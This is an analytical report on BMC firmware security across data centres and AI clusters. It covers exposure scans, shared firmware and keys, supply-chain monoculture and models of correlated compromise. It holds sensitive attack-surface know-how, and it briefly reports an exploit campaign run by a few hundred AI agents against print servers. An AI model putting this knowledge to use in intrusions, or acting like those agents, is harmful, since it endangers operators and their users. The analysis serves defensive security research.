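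Someone probably did use the flaw. In *BTS #54* (2025), a podcast by Eclypsium, the company that discovered it, the host Paul Asadoorian explains that CISA checks outside reports of exploitation before it adds an entry. The evidence about who used it is much weaker. Asadoorian mentioned several groups thought to be Chinese, but only after asking a language model who was likely responsible, and he said there was no definitive evidence against any group or country.

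CVE-2024-54085 was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, but attackers had been using BMCs for years. Moore dates the exploitation of CVE-2017-12542 to 2017 and 2018. The catalogue understates how often attackers have used BMCs because it covers only flaws that have a CVE number and, in most cases, a patch. An attack that relies on a default password does not appear in it.

### How Moore's team counted

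The largest measurement of exposed controllers comes from Moore's 2026 research. The team built its list of targets by running 79 searches for different classes of device on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Searching by network port alone returned mostly irrelevant results. One port returned 10,400 records, and adding a product's name cut them to 511, all from the right maker. After removing duplicates, the team had 170,869 addresses. The DEF CON slides also list a sweep of the internet's IPv4 addresses for IPMI as a source.

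The team's scanner then contacted each address on 63 ports and asked for information that devices give out before login. In all, 126,151 hosts answered. Moore's table of device types divides them as follows:

| Type of device | Hosts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoys | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unidentified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
| Serial console servers | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| Power units and other management devices | 1,597 | 1.3% |

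The decoys, often called honeypots, are systems that researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers and record what they do. The scanner used nine signs to recognise them, including a certificate that labelled the system a honeypot, a single address that appeared to hold two makers' BMCs, and 12 or more open ports, which is more than the real devices had. The team dropped two further tests because they also flagged real devices that shared an address. A count that included decoys could be too high by more than a quarter.

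For comparison, the team ran the same tests on 130,448 devices, nearly all of them BMCs, from companies' own inventories. Moore describes the sample only as anonymised, but the companies are presumably customers of runZero, which sells software for finding such devices, so they may not represent companies in general.

### Before and after the new findings

Moore's table gives two counts of the devices an attacker could take over without a credential. The first is based only on flaws that were already known, and the second adds those the team found in 2026.

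| | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices tested | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open through known flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open with the new flaws added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The hash figures are separate because an attacker who has a hash must still guess the password. None of the figures is a count of intrusions. The scanner looked for signs of each flaw without changing anything on the device.

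The second count was higher because the team knew about more flaws, not because the devices had become weaker. For the years before 2026, the lower figures are the better guide to what an ordinary attacker could do. The higher figures apply to anyone who has found the same flaws independently, and will apply to many more people once the details are public.

Moore kept the decoys in the public totals, which lowers every public percentage. Without them, about 2.5% of public devices were open to attack through known flaws, and about 29% through either known or new flaws. These figures are approximate because the decoy count comes from a slightly different pass of the scanner. Public devices were much less open than corporate ones to attack through known flaws, but about equally open when the new flaws were included.

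Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias. Attackers constantly probe the internet, so many of the easiest targets may already have been lost, repaired or disconnected. The adjusted figures fit this explanation, because nobody could have removed devices over flaws that were still unknown. But the figures would look the same if owners were more careful to patch the BMCs they put on the internet. Moore's table of older login modes, however, includes a higher rate for public hosts, 6.0% of which accepted a login with an empty username, against 2.5% in the corporate sample.

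### Why the tables disagree

The figures in Moore's two sets of slides come from several passes and do not all match. The largest differences are these:

| Measure | Table or slide | Public internet | Corporate sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered IPMI | The three 2013 weaknesses | 40,634 | not given |
| Answered IPMI | Public and corporate exposure compared | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Gave out a hash | The three 2013 weaknesses | 24,129 | not given |
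| Gave out a hash | Public and corporate exposure compared | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Easily taken over | Before-and-after table | 2.0% to 22.9% | 8.3% to 29.2% |
| Easily taken over | DEF CON exposure slide | 8% to 21% | 12% to 30% |

The DEF CON figures probably start higher because they include default and weak passwords. Counting another way in can only raise the total, though, so the devices or the tests must also have differed for the public figure to end lower. The 7,614 empty-username logins alone are about three times the number of public devices counted as open through known flaws in the before-and-after table. That table probably uses a stricter test, because some of the empty-username accounts may have no useful rights.

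TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that 54% of 86,000 public BMCs had at least one of the new flaws. This measure is broader than the share open to easy takeover, since many of the flaws require a login. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but both sets of slides put that share between a fifth and a third.

### Lava's count and the 2013 census

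Lava's count is smaller because it covered only IPMI. On 6 May 2026 its researchers found 36,872 public addresses that answered, of which 24,650 gave out a password hash. The second figure is close to Moore's 24,129, which makes both somewhat more credible, but both teams relied on Shodan and may have missed the same machines.

Counting only IPMI leaves out many BMCs. In Moore's table of services, Redfish answered on 84,765 public hosts, about twice as many as IPMI. A BMC with IPMI blocked but Redfish open would be missing from Lava's count and still be exposed to flaws like the MegaRAC bypass.

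Lava also compared the hashes with lists of common passwords. It found a match for 6,240 addresses that answered to an empty username and for 2,340 that answered to a named account. btw.media warns that a match is not the same as a successful login, and Lava did not generally establish that the passwords still worked or that anyone had used them. Moore's tables also show at least 3,065 devices that still had a default password printed in the maker's manual.

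About 39% of the vulnerable servers on Lava's map were in the United States, Techzine reports. Supermicro made more than half of the BMCs that responded. Nobody has compared that number with how many servers the company has sold, so we can't conclude that its customers are unusually careless.

Moore cites a 2013 census by Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman that found about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable. They presented it at a Usenix security workshop, and OODA Loop passed on the warning that attacks on BMCs could spread through a network. Moore's figure of 83,659 public BMCs suggests a modest fall since then, but the two studies used different methods and defined "vulnerable" differently. The world also has many more servers now, so the exposed share has probably fallen further than the count.

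Informal estimates vary even more. Vlad Babkin, the Eclypsium researcher who found the MegaRAC bypass, guessed in 2025 that about 15,000 BMCs were on the internet, less than a fifth of what Moore's team found a year later. He estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 MegaRAC controllers were exposed, down from about 4,000 in 2023. If that is right, most of the servers at risk from the bypass were on private networks, which an attacker would have to get into first.

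### What a scan cannot see

A scan can often identify a BMC's maker, but it rarely shows what the server does. Moore's team tried to find the network address of the server behind each of 87,735 controllers and succeeded for 2,758, or about 3%. Even that address does not show whether the machine trains AI models or hosts a shop's website, and the maker's name may not help, since Supermicro builds servers for both. An address can also be reassigned or lead to several machines, so the counts do not give exact numbers of servers or data centres.

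Well-designed AI clusters should be missing from these counts, because their BMCs, like those Chamorro and Weekly describe at Cloudflare, cannot be reached from the internet. Babkin assumes that a medium-sized data centre has at least 50,000 servers and that none of their BMCs has a public address. On that assumption, two such data centres would have more BMCs than Moore's team found on the public internet.

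A private network protects BMCs only from people who cannot enter it. At some GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tested, ordinary tenants could reach the BMC network, which an internet scan would not detect. The corporate sample is the nearest available guide to conditions inside such networks. Its rates are worrying, particularly the 47.4% of devices that gave out a hash, but it covers companies in general, and a new AI cluster may be better or worse.

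Some scans cannot show whether an operator has installed a patch. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet and warns network owners, looks for exposed Redfish interfaces that are probably MegaRAC. Its notice, *CRITICAL*, says the foundation cannot verify whether these interfaces still have one of the flaws Eclypsium reported earlier. For CVE-2024-54085, Babkin says the only precise test is to try the exploit, because each server maker numbers its firmware differently.

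Scans are weakest at detecting compromise. Lava could see the ransom note because an extortionist wanted people to read it. An intruder who adds an account or plants an implant has no reason to change anything visible from outside. Even the owner may not notice the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013) carried a warning that activity on a BMC is "essentially invisible" without hardware expertise or root access to the BMC.

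### Rare attacks or poor detection?

Babkin suggests that attackers seemed to take so long to exploit BMC flaws either because such attacks are hard to carry out or because defenders have not been finding them.

Attacks are probably rare, because an attacker usually has to get onto the management network first, and one who has got that far often has easier options, such as the stolen credentials that sufficed at Hugging Face. Babkin adds that attackers had to crack hashes or exploit memory errors to use the older BMC flaws. Lack of skill only partly explains the rarity, though, because using a default password takes no skill, and Moore and the security company Rapid7 released free tools for the 2013 weaknesses in July of that year.

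Poor detection is just as plausible, because a compromised BMC can hide an intrusion. JungleSec and the iLO 4 extortionists demanded money, and iLOBleed could wipe disks. Owners investigate when they find encrypted files or empty disks, but someone who wanted to copy model weights would avoid causing either. The MegaRAC case doesn't fit this pattern, but nobody has published how it was discovered.

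The number of known intrusions depends on both the number of attacks and the chance that defenders notice each one, so it is not enough to estimate the total. Ten known intrusions could mean ten in total if defenders notice every one, or a thousand if they notice one in a hundred. The survivor bias that Moore reports is mild evidence that attacks on internet-facing BMCs are more common than the list of known cases suggests, but it provides no information about private AI clusters.

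Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Firmware from randomly chosen servers.** Investigators could read the BMC's flash directly, without relying on the BMC's own report, and compare it with the maker's original. If 3,000 randomly chosen controllers from AI clusters were all clean, the true rate of such implants there would very probably be below one in a thousand. This test would miss an intruder who logged in, did some damage and left the firmware unchanged.
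- **Traffic between BMCs.** Babkin says that one BMC trying to contact another is a sign of an attack, because it should not normally happen. Operators who record management traffic could publish how often they see it, including when they see none.
- **Records from decoys.** A decoy that imitates a BMC logs attacks whether or not any victim notices them. It would show how often attackers try each flaw over the internet, but not what happens inside private networks.
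- **Examination of BMCs after other break-ins.** Investigators usually concentrate on the host. If they routinely checked its BMC too and rarely found anything, the case for rarity would become much stronger.

It would also help to know how the victims of the MegaRAC attacks discovered them. The lack of other reports is somewhat reassuring if they noticed the intruders through routine monitoring of their BMCs, but if they found out by accident, other victims probably still don't know they were attacked.

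## Why is the same flaw present at so many sites?

The MegaRAC login bypass turned up in three makers' servers because all three had built AMI's firmware into their products. Much server firmware spreads this way. A few companies make the controller chips, a few groups write the code that runs on them, and contract manufacturers build machines for brands that may have written little of that code. A mistake made early in this supply chain reaches every product that uses the part, unless a later company notices and removes it.

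### From chip to server brand

The first shared component is the BMC's own processor. Taipei Times (2024) reported that ASPEED, a Taiwanese chip designer, had 70% of the world market for these chips in late 2024, and DIGITIMES still described it as dominant in March 2026. Server makers that buy the same chip get the same hardware defaults. To fix the Pantsdown flaw, each maker had to correct ASPEED's default in its own firmware, and some did not.

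ASPEED's share may shrink somewhat. Liu (2026), in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*, reports that ASPEED's competitor Nuvoton expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, partly because its new customers include cloud providers and startups.

The list of firmware suppliers is similarly short. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* calls AMI the leading provider of BMC firmware and puts MegaRAC in "hundreds of thousands of servers". According to Moore, the open-source alternative, OpenBMC, runs on hyperscalers' machines and on those from Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C, and is probably the future of the field. Most makers base their host firmware on EDK II. AMI also sells host firmware based on EDK II, so one motherboard may carry AMI's code on both the BMC and the host.

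Contract manufacturers such as Quanta, which made some of Cloudflare's servers, come next. Some of their machines are sold under well-known brands, and others go directly to large buyers. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts direct sales at 53.9% of the world's server revenue between April and June 2026. Dell had 13.4%, Supermicro 6.1%, Lenovo 5.1% and HPE 3.5%. Because a GPU server costs about 13 times as much as an ordinary one, these shares reflect spending on AI more than the number of machines.

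Market shares by brand are also a poor measure of how varied the firmware is. An operator who buys from two brands to avoid depending on one may still get MegaRAC from both.

### One line of AMI code

NIST's *CVE-2023-25505 Detail* (2023) describes a memory error in the BMC of the DGX-1, an early NVIDIA AI server, and locates it in AMI's code, in the part of MegaRAC that handles IPMI. An attacker with a suitable account could use the error to crash the BMC, read data from it or run code on it.

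NVIDIA's researchers found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware, which NVIDIA describes as widely used across the industry and "not just in NVIDIA systems". AMI wrote the fixes and coordinated them with its customers, while NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers so that its own customers would hear sooner. This helped owners of NVIDIA's DGX systems, but the same flaw can now appear in the public catalogue under more than one number. Someone who owns a different brand of server with the same code might read an entry about NVIDIA's product and assume that it doesn't apply.

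AMI's default settings spread along with its code. One of the flaws that Eclypsium reported in 2023 let an outside caller pass as the host, much as the 2025 bypass did. Another was a developer function that let a caller run their own code on the BMC with full rights. AMI had left this function on by default, so it was on in every product that included it unless the maker turned it off.

A break-in at one company in the chain can also expose the others. In August 2022 Eclypsium learned that AMI's source code had been online for more than a year. Extortionists had published it after a ransomware attack on Gigabyte, which builds servers with AMI's firmware. Eclypsium thinks few people had managed to use the files, because the last part of the archive was not linked and the download kept failing. Its own researchers succeeded and found several MegaRAC flaws by reading the code. Anyone with the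 files could also look for flaws in products from Gigabyte's competitors, even though those companies had not been attacked.

### What AI clusters add

A company's server room often holds machines of several ages and makes. An AI cluster is more uniform because its owner usually buys the servers together and a training run works best on machines of equal speed.

Each rack also contains more controllers than before. ASPEED told Taipei Times that a rack built around NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs, needs 87 BMCs, compared with 12 for a rack of older H100 servers. Taipei Times (2025) later gave 71 for the GB300 version, and a May 2026 DIGITIMES headline about Nuvoton put the count at 120. These figures come from companies that sell the chips, and they may not all cover the same parts. But even the lowest is about six times the H100 figure, so a flaw in a popular controller could be present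 dozens of times in one rack.

Published blueprints, called reference architectures, make separate sites resemble one another. A reference architecture is a tested design that lists the parts of a cluster and how to connect them. NVIDIA (2026) released the current one for its ready-made cluster, the DGX SuperPOD, on 20 April. NVIDIA says the design has a "specific bill of materials for both hardware and software". It repeats a unit of 72 identical DGX Rubin NVL8 servers as often as the customer needs. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* works through an example with eight units, or 4,608 GPUs, and gives figures for a cluster twice that size.

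NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* covers the cluster's networks, and NVIDIA's *Management Servers* covers the machines that control it. The design as a whole divides the choices as follows:

| Part | Fixed by the design | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | Model, including its BMC and DPU | Arrangement in racks, to suit power and cooling |
| Control servers | Ten machines, their roles and network connections | Make and model, above a minimum specification |
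| Management network | Switch models, layout and separation from users | The outside connection |
| Orchestration | Mission Control, with its installation and scheduling software, and Slurm | Daily operation |
| Storage | Performance requirements and connections | A certified supplier for fast storage, and the system for users' files |
| Building | Links to the cluster software | The building management system |

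Some weak points therefore come with the design. Five of the ten control servers connect to both the in-band network and the out-of-band network that carries BMC traffic, compared with only two general management servers in the design for DGX B300 clusters. An intruder who takes over one of the five would have a path towards the BMCs, and could expect the same path at any other site that follows the design. The out-of-band network still carries IPMI, which Moore advises operators to switch off.

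The control servers are less uniform than the machines they control. NVIDIA specifies the number of processor cores, a terabyte of memory and a BMC that supports remote media, but does not name a manufacturer. The control servers' BMC firmware may therefore differ from that of the GPU servers and from one site to the next, although a buyer who picks a popular brand may well get firmware that many other sites also use.

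Two sites built from one design can differ in their passwords and in when they install updates, since both are presumably part of daily operation. They may also differ in how they separate tenants. NVIDIA designed the SuperPOD for a single tenant, and a customer who converts it into a shared cloud does so at their own risk. The operator must then build the separation between tenants, and SemiAnalysis found such separation faulty at several GPU clouds.

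NVIDIA also publishes designs for clusters that other companies build. For the GB300 NVL72, NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists functions that the BMC must have and requires host firmware that supports network boot. Makers can meet such a requirement with different code, but every server built to the design will have firmware that handles network traffic.

Cisco follows NVIDIA's GB300 design but uses its own switches, which its management software configures from built-in templates. Supermicro offers blueprints for data centres based on NVIDIA's newer Rubin platforms. NVIDIA's orchestration software, Mission Control, has an even wider reach. According to NVIDIA, it also manages GB-series systems from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. Four sites could therefore buy servers from four different brands and manage them all with the same program.

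The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, may spread common parts in a similar way. In August ASPEED Technology (2026) announced that it would present two open architectures, one for server management and one for platform security, at one of the project's summits. Manufacturers that adopt the same architecture would share its protections and any mistakes in its design.

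### Shared code

Two sites can resemble each other in four ways that matter to an intruder: they may run the same code, accept the same secrets, use the same configuration, or give access to the same outside company. Each similarity needs a different fix, and two sites can share one without sharing the others.

Shared code is the most familiar. The sites run the same program and have the same flaw until each installs a fix.

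Similar flaws can also occur in codebases that share no code. Three separate codebases, one of which Moore attributes to "a third team", lack the same check on session protections, and all three implement IPMI. An operator who changes makers but keeps IPMI would therefore still have the hash leak and might still lack the check.

### Shared secrets

Moore's scans give an idea of how many controllers in service have a secret built into their firmware, or another that makers set identically on many units:

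| What the controllers have in common | Number found |
|---|---|
| The maker's default certificate | 24,604 |
| A private key published in firmware | 13,669 |
| The factory password for SNMP monitoring | 11,761 |
| Dell's default administrator password | 1,442 |
| The default of AMI and ASRock | 1,138 |
| A default of Supermicro, Lenovo, IBM or Huawei | 485 |
| A shared key that identifies the BMC over SSH | 114 |

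The rows come from different scans and can overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. Moore does not say how many controllers the 13,669 were drawn from. If they were all among the 126,151 hosts that answered the internet scan, they would make up about 11% of those hosts.

A BMC uses a private key of this kind to prove its identity when an administrator connects. The key alone does not let an attacker log in, but an attacker who has it and can intercept the connection could pose as the BMC and collect the administrator's password. The operator can prevent this by installing a new key and certificate on each BMC.

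Other shared keys have different uses. AMI published a key in its firmware for issuing the certificates that some programs use to log in to Redfish, so an outsider might be able to issue one too. Dell used one key to set up controllers across four generations of its products, which Moore rates as low risk. Supermicro's single encryption key is useful only to an attacker who already has a password store.

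Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reports that some Supermicro BMC images are signed with a key labelled as a test key. Binarly had not found the private key in public. If it leaked, an attacker could sign altered start-up code that every BMC trusting the test key would accept, and changing passwords would not help.

Moore found 694 HPE controllers, at 84 organisations, that used factory passwords. The flaw they have in common is a password format that is easy to guess, rather than a shared secret. Of the 686 password values Moore recovered, 679 appeared on only one controller, so knowing one controller's password usually does not open another.

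The sites may also share a set-up procedure. Of the 694 controllers, 490 were in blades, which are thin servers that slot into a common enclosure. Administrators set up blades through the enclosure rather than one at a time, so they may never have had a reason to log in to each controller and change its password. AI clusters also rely on automatic installation, and they would have the same weakness if the installation software left the factory password in place.

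Of the 694, 669 were older iLO 4 models. Moore found one iLO 5 on its factory password and no iLO 6. Moore did not finish searching the password format that these newer models use, so the counts do not show that owners of newer models are more careful.

Lava's results also suggest that many passwords are predictable. According to Help Net Security, Lava judged that about a third of the password hashes it collected could be cracked using public word lists or known factory formats.

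### Shared configuration and shared access

Two sites share a configuration when their operators have made the same choices about settings, accounts and connections, whether or not the software has a flaw. Reference designs and templates lead different companies to make the same choices. Eclypsium points out that data centres within one company tend to standardise on one hardware platform, and a backup site in another region may have the same weaknesses as the site it is meant to replace.

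If a template gives an account too many rights, as at Hugging Face, each cluster built from it starts with the same flaw. Correcting the template protects new clusters, but someone still has to correct the existing ones, because an update usually leaves a bad setting in place. A good template can also spread a safe setting to operators who would not have thought of it.

Finally, several sites can share a supplier or operator that has access to their systems. An intruder who steals that company's credentials may not need a flaw in any of those systems to get in.

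With several AI products, an outside company installs, supports or hosts the equipment. NVIDIA's own staff lead the installation of a SuperPOD, and customers can pay for continuing help. In *Built to Accelerate* (2026), Supermicro offers one team for everything from the site survey to ongoing support. NVIDIA also sells a service that comes preconfigured in 45 markets, in data centres where Equinix rents out server space. None of these companies states in these sources how much remote access its staff keep after installation, so a customer would have to check the terms to judge the risk.

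The connection is clearer in Cisco's Hyperfabric, a system for clusters of up to 1,152 GPUs. The cluster is on the customer's premises, but a cloud controller manages it. If one cloud service manages many customers' clusters, an intruder who took it over might be able to change settings at all of them. The intruder's reach would depend on how well Cisco separates its customers and on what the controller is allowed to change.

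### What operators gain from sameness

Companies have good reasons to standardise, including security. When NVIDIA reported its 18 findings, AMI could prepare fixes for all its customers. If each server maker had written its own firmware, NVIDIA's work would have protected one product, and other researchers would have had to start again on the next. Eclypsium, which has reported many flaws to AMI, called the company's response "exceptional" and said AMI reproduced the reported flaws quickly.

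Shared code can also attract more reviewers. Companies with large security teams have reason to examine the code they depend on, as Google and Anthropic did with EDK II, and smaller users benefit from what they find. But wide use does not guarantee much review, as EDK II's unmaintained network package shows. Each company may have assumed that another was maintaining it.

Uniform clusters are also easier to run. NVIDIA says that building from standard units cuts deployment from months to weeks, and that it tests the software first on its own research cluster, which has the same architecture. An operator with hundreds of identical servers can try an update on a few of them and be fairly confident that it will work on the rest. With several makes of BMC, the same staff would have to follow several sets of advisories and test each make's updates separately, and would probably fall behind on some.

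Mixing brands would not have avoided the flaws of 2026. runZero's list of affected products includes several makers' own firmware as well as firmware shared across brands, so an operator with mixed brands could have had different flaws in different racks. That could slow an intruder, but the operator would also have to wait for fixes from several makers.

### Where hyperscalers differ

Hyperscalers differ most from other operators in the accelerators and racks they use. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, list Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPU, AI chips the companies designed for themselves, among the rivals to NVIDIA's rack-scale systems. Stolarski and colleagues put sales of servers with accelerators other than GPUs at $27.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier. A flaw in NVIDIA's GPU controllers or in Mission Control would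 not affect a rack that uses neither.

Hyperscalers share more of the lower layers of their systems with other operators, including OpenBMC and, at Microsoft, EDK II's network code. Eclypsium also says that AMI's customers include cloud providers. A hyperscaler that moves from ASPEED's chips to Nuvoton's still has only a short list of suppliers to choose from.

The larger difference is who can repair the code. A company that builds its own version of OpenBMC, as Cloudflare chose to do, can install a fix as soon as its engineers have tested it, while a smaller GPU cloud that buys finished servers has to wait for the manufacturer to release one.

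Fewer outsiders can examine private designs, and a hyperscaler may copy one design across all its regions. A mistake by its own engineers would not appear at other companies, but it could be present in every data centre it runs.

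## When can one exploit chain work at many sites?

A flaw can be present at every site built to one design without giving an intruder all of those sites. For the same exploit chain to work at any one of them, five conditions have to hold there:

1. The site has every flaw the chain uses and has not patched any of them.
2. The intruder can reach the first flaw.
3. The exploit fits the firmware build that the site runs.
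4. The later steps succeed, up to whatever the intruder came for.
5. Staff detect the intrusion too late to stop it.

Each condition depends partly on things that sites have in common and partly on local choices.

| Condition | What sites may share | What each site decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw present and unpatched | The code, and the date of the maker's fix | When to install the fix |
| Path to the flaw | A network design, or a supplier with access | Firewall rules and separation of tenants |
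| Exploit fits the build | The maker, model and firmware version | When to change version |
| Later steps succeed | The BMC's powers over the host | Passwords, UEFI settings and encryption |
| Detection comes too late | Monitoring that does not cover BMCs | Alerts and staffing |

An exploit chain can work at the most sites before the vendor releases a fix, because even careful operators still have the flaw. After the release, the chain stops working at each site as the operator installs the fix. Patching any one flaw in the chain is enough to break it, at least until the intruder finds a substitute.

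Whether an exploit works across different builds depends on the kind of flaw. A login bypass that relies on a missing check should work on every build that lacks the check. An exploit for a memory error usually needs adapting for each build, as with the EDK II flaw. Within one build, the same exploit may work every time. For example, HPE's iLO 4 does not randomise its memory layout, and Moore's exploit chain against it recovered the same data after two separate restarts without adjustment.

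When an intruder attacks sites one after another, earlier victims can warn later ones, but a coordinated attack may leave no time for that. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management server used by schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting work. When the main campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries.

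The campaign shows that one set of exploits can work at hundreds of sites, but the agents took their list of targets from an internet scanning service. An AI cluster with a private management network would not appear on such a list. To repeat the attack on such clusters, an intruder would need a separate way into each one, or access through a supplier that serves several.

### Twenty sites

If 20 sites each have a 5% chance of compromise in a given year, the expected number of compromised sites is 20 × 0.05, or one, whether or not the sites have anything in common. But the chance that many sites are compromised at once depends almost entirely on what they have in common.

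There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 sites. If the sites are independent, the chance that a particular ten are compromised and the other ten are not is 0.05^10 × 0.95^10. Multiplying the two numbers and adding the smaller chances for 11 to 20 sites gives a chance of about 1 in 90 million that at least ten sites are compromised.

At the other extreme, one cause decides the fate of all 20. They all fall with a chance of 5%, and otherwise none does.

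Real sites lie in between. Suppose a fifth of each site's risk comes from a common cause and the rest is local. The common cause then has a 1% chance of occurring, and each site has an additional local risk of about 4%.

| How the risk arises | No site falls | Ten or more fall | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently at each site | 36% | about 1 in 90 million | 1 |
| One-fifth from a common cause | 43% | about 1% | 1 |
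| Entirely from a common cause | 95% | 5% | 1 |

Making just a fifth of the risk shared by all sites multiplies the chance of losing ten or more by almost 900,000. The average risk per site stays the same, so an operator who looks only at that average would miss the change. The 5% and the fifth are illustrations, not estimates, but the same pattern appears whenever individual risks are small.

A common cause is worse than independent causes when the operator relies on some sites to take over from others, but not when a thief needs only one site. If 20 sites hold copies of the same model weights and each has a 5% chance of being open, the thief has a 64% chance of finding at least one open site when the sites are independent. That chance is 5% when a single cause determines whether all of them are open.

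Suppose an intruder has a working exploit chain and all 20 sites have the flaw it uses, but each site has only a 30% chance of offering a path to that flaw. If the chain succeeds wherever there is a path, six sites are expected to fall. If the paths arise independently, the chance that ten or more sites fall is about 5%, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 1,000. If all 20 operators instead copied one network template that has a 30% chance of leaving a path open, the expected number is still six, but either all 20 sites fall or none does.

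The other conditions reduce the number further. If the exploit worked on the firmware at only half of the reachable sites, an attacker would be expected to compromise three. If operators cut the share of reachable sites from 30% to 10%, the expected number would fall from six to two, even though every site still had the flaw.

### The monoculture debate

Security researchers have argued for more than 20 years about how dangerous this sameness is. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against it. At the time, Microsoft's Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and worms such as Slammer and Nimda were spreading rapidly between Windows computers because each new target was much like the last.

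Geer and colleagues write that replication, such as a backup generator or a second database, protects against random faults. It does little against an attack on a shared flaw, because extra computers with the same flaw fall to the same attack. Their remedy is diversification, which means using more than one kind of system. They compare it to growing more than one crop so that a single blight cannot destroy the whole harvest.

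An industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft published the paper, but said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Their reasoning about replication does not depend on Microsoft or on worms. An intruder who attacks 20 sites directly, as the AI agents did with the print servers, gains just as much from a shared flaw as one who releases a worm.

Critics first objected to the cost of diversity. In *Monoculture*, a short exchange between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Dave Aucsmith points out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one. The comparison also shows the risk of standardising, since a defect in a standard aircraft can ground a fleet.

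In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 paper, identified three weaknesses in its argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than one billion machines it could have infected. Second, diversity takes more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert staff have set up. Third, two or three products provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties in a traditional potato crop, and they give an attacker more places to look for a weakness.

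The Storm figures are good evidence that local conditions matter, at least for home and office computers. They are weaker evidence about AI clusters, where a common design and management software remove many of the differences that Schneier lists. The point about extra places to attack agrees with the 20-site example, where independence makes a mass compromise much less likely but a break-in at one or more sites more likely.

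A workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, produced a more useful way to divide the problem. The report by Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three classes of attack:

| Class of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in settings | Helps the defender, because experts can prepare one safe configuration |
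| Technology | Errors in the program or its design | Helps the attacker, because one exploit works everywhere |
| Trust | Machines that wrongly trust one another | Needs separate defences; varied systems can make it worse |

The first two classes both occur in AI data centres. The storage driver's excessive rights at Hugging Face and the missing InfiniBand keys at GPU clouds were configuration mistakes, which a well-made standard configuration could have prevented. The MegaRAC bypass and the EDK II flaw were errors in shared code, where uniformity is a disadvantage. The workshop's participants believed configuration attacks were the most common but had no data to confirm it.

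*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". Sites keep the uniform configuration but vary the programs automatically. With address space layout randomisation, for example, an exploit that depends on a fixed memory layout usually crashes the program instead of taking it over.

The AMI firmware that NVIDIA studied was identical across copies of the same build and lacked this randomisation, so an exploit that worked on one copy would probably work on the others. Adding randomisation would make exploits for memory errors harder to reuse across sites. It would not fix logins that skip a check or keys that are identical on every unit, which account for many of the flaws Moore found.

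### Do independent programs fail independently?

An operator could also buy firmware from makers that share no code. This would reduce shared failures most if separate teams made unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At the time, engineers were proposing to run several independently written versions of a critical program and take a majority vote on the result.

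Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system, all from the same specification, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on one million random test cases.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults were shared by two or more programs, including programs from different universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

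Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They caution that they tested one small problem, and that their result does not mean multiple versions are useless.

Their figures support that caution. At least one program failed on about 16,500 of the million cases, and on more than 90% of those only one program failed. With 27 copies of a single program, every failure would have affected all 27. The separately written programs therefore shared far fewer failures than identical copies would have, though far more than they would have if their failures were independent. An attacker might benefit more from the shared faults than these numbers suggest, because attackers look for inputs that cause failures instead of choosing them at random.

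In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If makers have AI write more of their firmware, buying from different makers may not prevent such errors.

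The agents' programs still did better in groups, with the average number of failures falling from 387 to 131 when three of them voted. A data centre would not get this benefit just by mixing brands of BMC, because the controllers do not vote. If one accepts a forged login, the intruder gets in even if the others would have rejected it.

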